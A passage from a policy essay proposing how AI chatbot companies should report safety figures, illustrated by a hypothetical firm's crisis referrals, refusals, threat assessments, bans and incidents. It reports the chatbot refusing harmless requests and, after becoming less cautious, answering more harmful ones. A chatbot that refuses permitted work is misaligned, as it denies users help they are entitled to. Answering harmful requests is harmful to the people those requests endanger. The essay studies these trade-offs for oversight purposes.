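Every row counts accounts, so readers can subtract one row from another. The table also includes each account's result, even if that came in January 2027. If Wrenfield had instead counted everything that happened during the calendar year, the reviews would have included some flags from 2025 and missed some from December 2026, and the rows wouldn't add up.

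### How an assessor would read it

The best news is that Wrenfield missed fewer users who showed signs of suicidal planning, about 30,000 a month in 2026 compared with 32,000 in 2025, although it had 10 million more users. The share of users showing these signs didn't change, so their number grew only with the audience, from 80,000 to 100,000 a month. The 83% rise in the number of people who got a crisis referral is therefore not evidence of a surge in distress.

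The improvement also led to more unnecessary referrals. In an average month, about 40,000 of the 110,000 people who got a referral showed no signs of suicidal planning, up from 12,000 the year before. Most people would accept that, since an unnecessary hotline number does little harm.

The refusal figures are less encouraging. The model refused about half as many harmless requests as before, but it answered 1.5 times as many harmful ones. Wrenfield seems to have made its chatbot more useful partly by making it less cautious. An assessor should ask what kinds of harmful request it answered, because a 6% answer rate would be alarming for requests about weapons but much less so for requests for insults.

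The second automated check is the weak point in Wrenfield's figures on violence. Wrenfield's reviewers read a random 3,000 of the 150,000 accounts the check dismissed and found three that should have gone to a threat assessment. That suggests it wrongly dismissed about 150 accounts in total. Staff assessed 400, so the software may be discarding about a quarter of the serious cases. Because this estimate is based on only three accounts, the true number wrongly dismissed could be anywhere between about 30 and 440, and Wrenfield should check a larger sample soon.

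The police found a real threat in 18 of the 60 referrals, or 30%. If every case without a clear answer was also a real threat, the share would be 75%. The range is wide mainly because a third of the referrals got no reply, which Wrenfield can't fix alone. Wrenfield also discloses that police later charged one of the 340 users it had assessed but not referred. A regulator should read that user's file, although one case doesn't prove that the referral threshold is too high.

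If 3% of Wrenfield's bans in 2026 were wrong, it wrongly banned about 9,900 people. It reversed 1,800 bans on appeal, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, fewer than one in five of the wrongly banned people got their accounts back.

Near misses rose from 8 to 21, while the typical time to discovery fell from 40 days to 9. This suggests staff are noticing more problems, though more could also be going wrong. Overall, the assessor would conclude that Wrenfield has become safer for suicidal users but less safe against misuse. Both judgments rest on figures from samples that only Wrenfield has seen, so an auditor should check those figures next.

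### Objections

A small number rarely identifies anyone on its own, but it can when combined with other details. For example, OpenAI published that it disclosed data after exactly one emergency request, and Automattic lists a single request from Norway that specified seven accounts. But if a company made one police referral in Iceland and gave the month and the type of threat, neighbours might guess whom it concerned. Companies should therefore publish exact totals by country and exact totals by type of danger, but they should not break the figures down by both at once where the numbers are small.

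Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number from the total. Suppose Wrenfield reports 60 referrals, lists 38 in the United States, 12 in Brazil and 7 in Canada, and leaves the entry for Iceland blank. Anyone can subtract to find that Iceland had three. Wrenfield should list the three under "other countries" without naming Iceland. A median can also reveal a single case, since the median of one value is that value. OpenAI withholds medians in its European report when a category contains only one notice.

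The Tech Coalition warns companies not to publish details that offenders could exploit. As with audit results, this risk justifies withholding prompts and detection thresholds, but not the error rate for a category as broad as fraud. Publishing such rates has a real drawback, because scammers could use them to choose the laxest chatbot. But persistent scammers can find it anyway by trying several, while ordinary users and regulators can't easily do so.

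Cost is the strongest objection, at least for small firms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that sampling is affordable because companies need to check only a small share of conversations, software can do much of the sorting, and many companies already employ moderators. That argument holds for Wrenfield, where grading 100,000 users a year at ten minutes each would take about eight full-time reviewers. But the sample a company needs depends mostly on how rare the problem is, not on the company's size. If a firm with 50,000 users sampled 2,000 of them, it would expect to find four people in crisis but could easily find one or eight by chance.

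Small firms should therefore report less. Global Partners Digital (2020) separates what any company should publish from what it expects only of larger ones. A chatbot company with few users could publish its definitions, counts and incidents, and run test conversations instead of estimating how common rare problems are. Small firms should still have to report serious incidents, because a small companion app can harm a child as badly as ChatGPT can. SB 796, the other Virginia bill, would go too far by exempting operators with fewer than 500,000 monthly users even from reporting deaths.

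Large companies object instead to the cost of meeting many countries' rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that dozens of countries could impose different reporting rules on a handful of international companies, which would lead to piecemeal reports. That is a reason to adopt a common specification rather than to require less reporting. Bommasani and colleagues also argue for a common specification, since one set of figures could satisfy several governments.

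Any figure that becomes a target can also change behaviour for the worse. If regulators praised companies for giving many crisis referrals, a company could show a hotline number in every conversation. The specification therefore pairs figures that are hard to improve together by cheating. Showing the number every time would reach everyone in crisis, but nearly all the referrals would go to people who weren't. Careless banning would likewise raise the rate of wrongful bans. A company could still cheat by grading its samples generously, so an auditor should regrade a few hundred cases.

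Finally, a yearly report is too slow for some purposes. If Wrenfield's model began answering more harmful requests after an update in March 2026, readers might not learn of it until February 2027, when the company might have replaced the model twice. Bommasani and colleagues describe a sensible solution from US financial regulation. Listed companies file an annual report, shorter quarterly reports, and separate notices for sudden events such as bankruptcy. Chatbot companies could do the same, and mark the date of each major model update beside their half-yearly figures. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report, due every six months, would fit this pattern.

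### What to publish, what to keep confidential and what can't wait

| In the yearly report | For a regulator or auditor only | In public at once |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, rates and error rates | Samples and grades, without users' names | Corrections to published figures |
| The criteria for police referrals, in words | The scores at which software flags a message | Changes to those criteria |
| The number of accounts referred, and of those assessed but not referred | The reasons for each decision | – |
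| Incidents, in an anonymised list | Full investigations, including prompts that defeated a safeguard | A first notice of any serious incident |
| How often the model failed safety tests | The test questions | Faults that users can guard against |

The middle column partly follows Owen's proposal. Owen wants a regulator to see when a company's software flagged something, which thresholds applied and when the company decided not to act, but the regulator would not receive the conversations. Vetted researchers would get more detailed data on systemic risks. For a chatbot, that could include private conversations, so Owen leaves open how researchers' access should work.

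Legislators disagree about whether incident reports should be public. HB 635 would make companies publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents, while SB 796 would have them report deaths, suicide attempts and similar events to Virginia's attorney general within 15 days. Gluck and Fryc's tracker of chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum also describes reports going either to an attorney general or onto a public website. A law could require both, since the attorney general needs the details of a death quickly and in confidence, and the public needs to know later how many deaths there were and what went wrong.

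Companies also shouldn't be the only source of incident reports. American drug makers must pass on reports of side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, doctors and patients can send their own, and the agency publishes the data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. They warn that readers can misinterpret such data without statistical care. A chatbot company's annual report could help by giving the number of users.

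JCOTS suggests reviewing the quality of companies' reports a year after a law takes effect. The review could identify figures that nobody uses, and dropping them would reduce the cost of reporting. Figures meant to show a trend should stay until there are at least two reports to compare.
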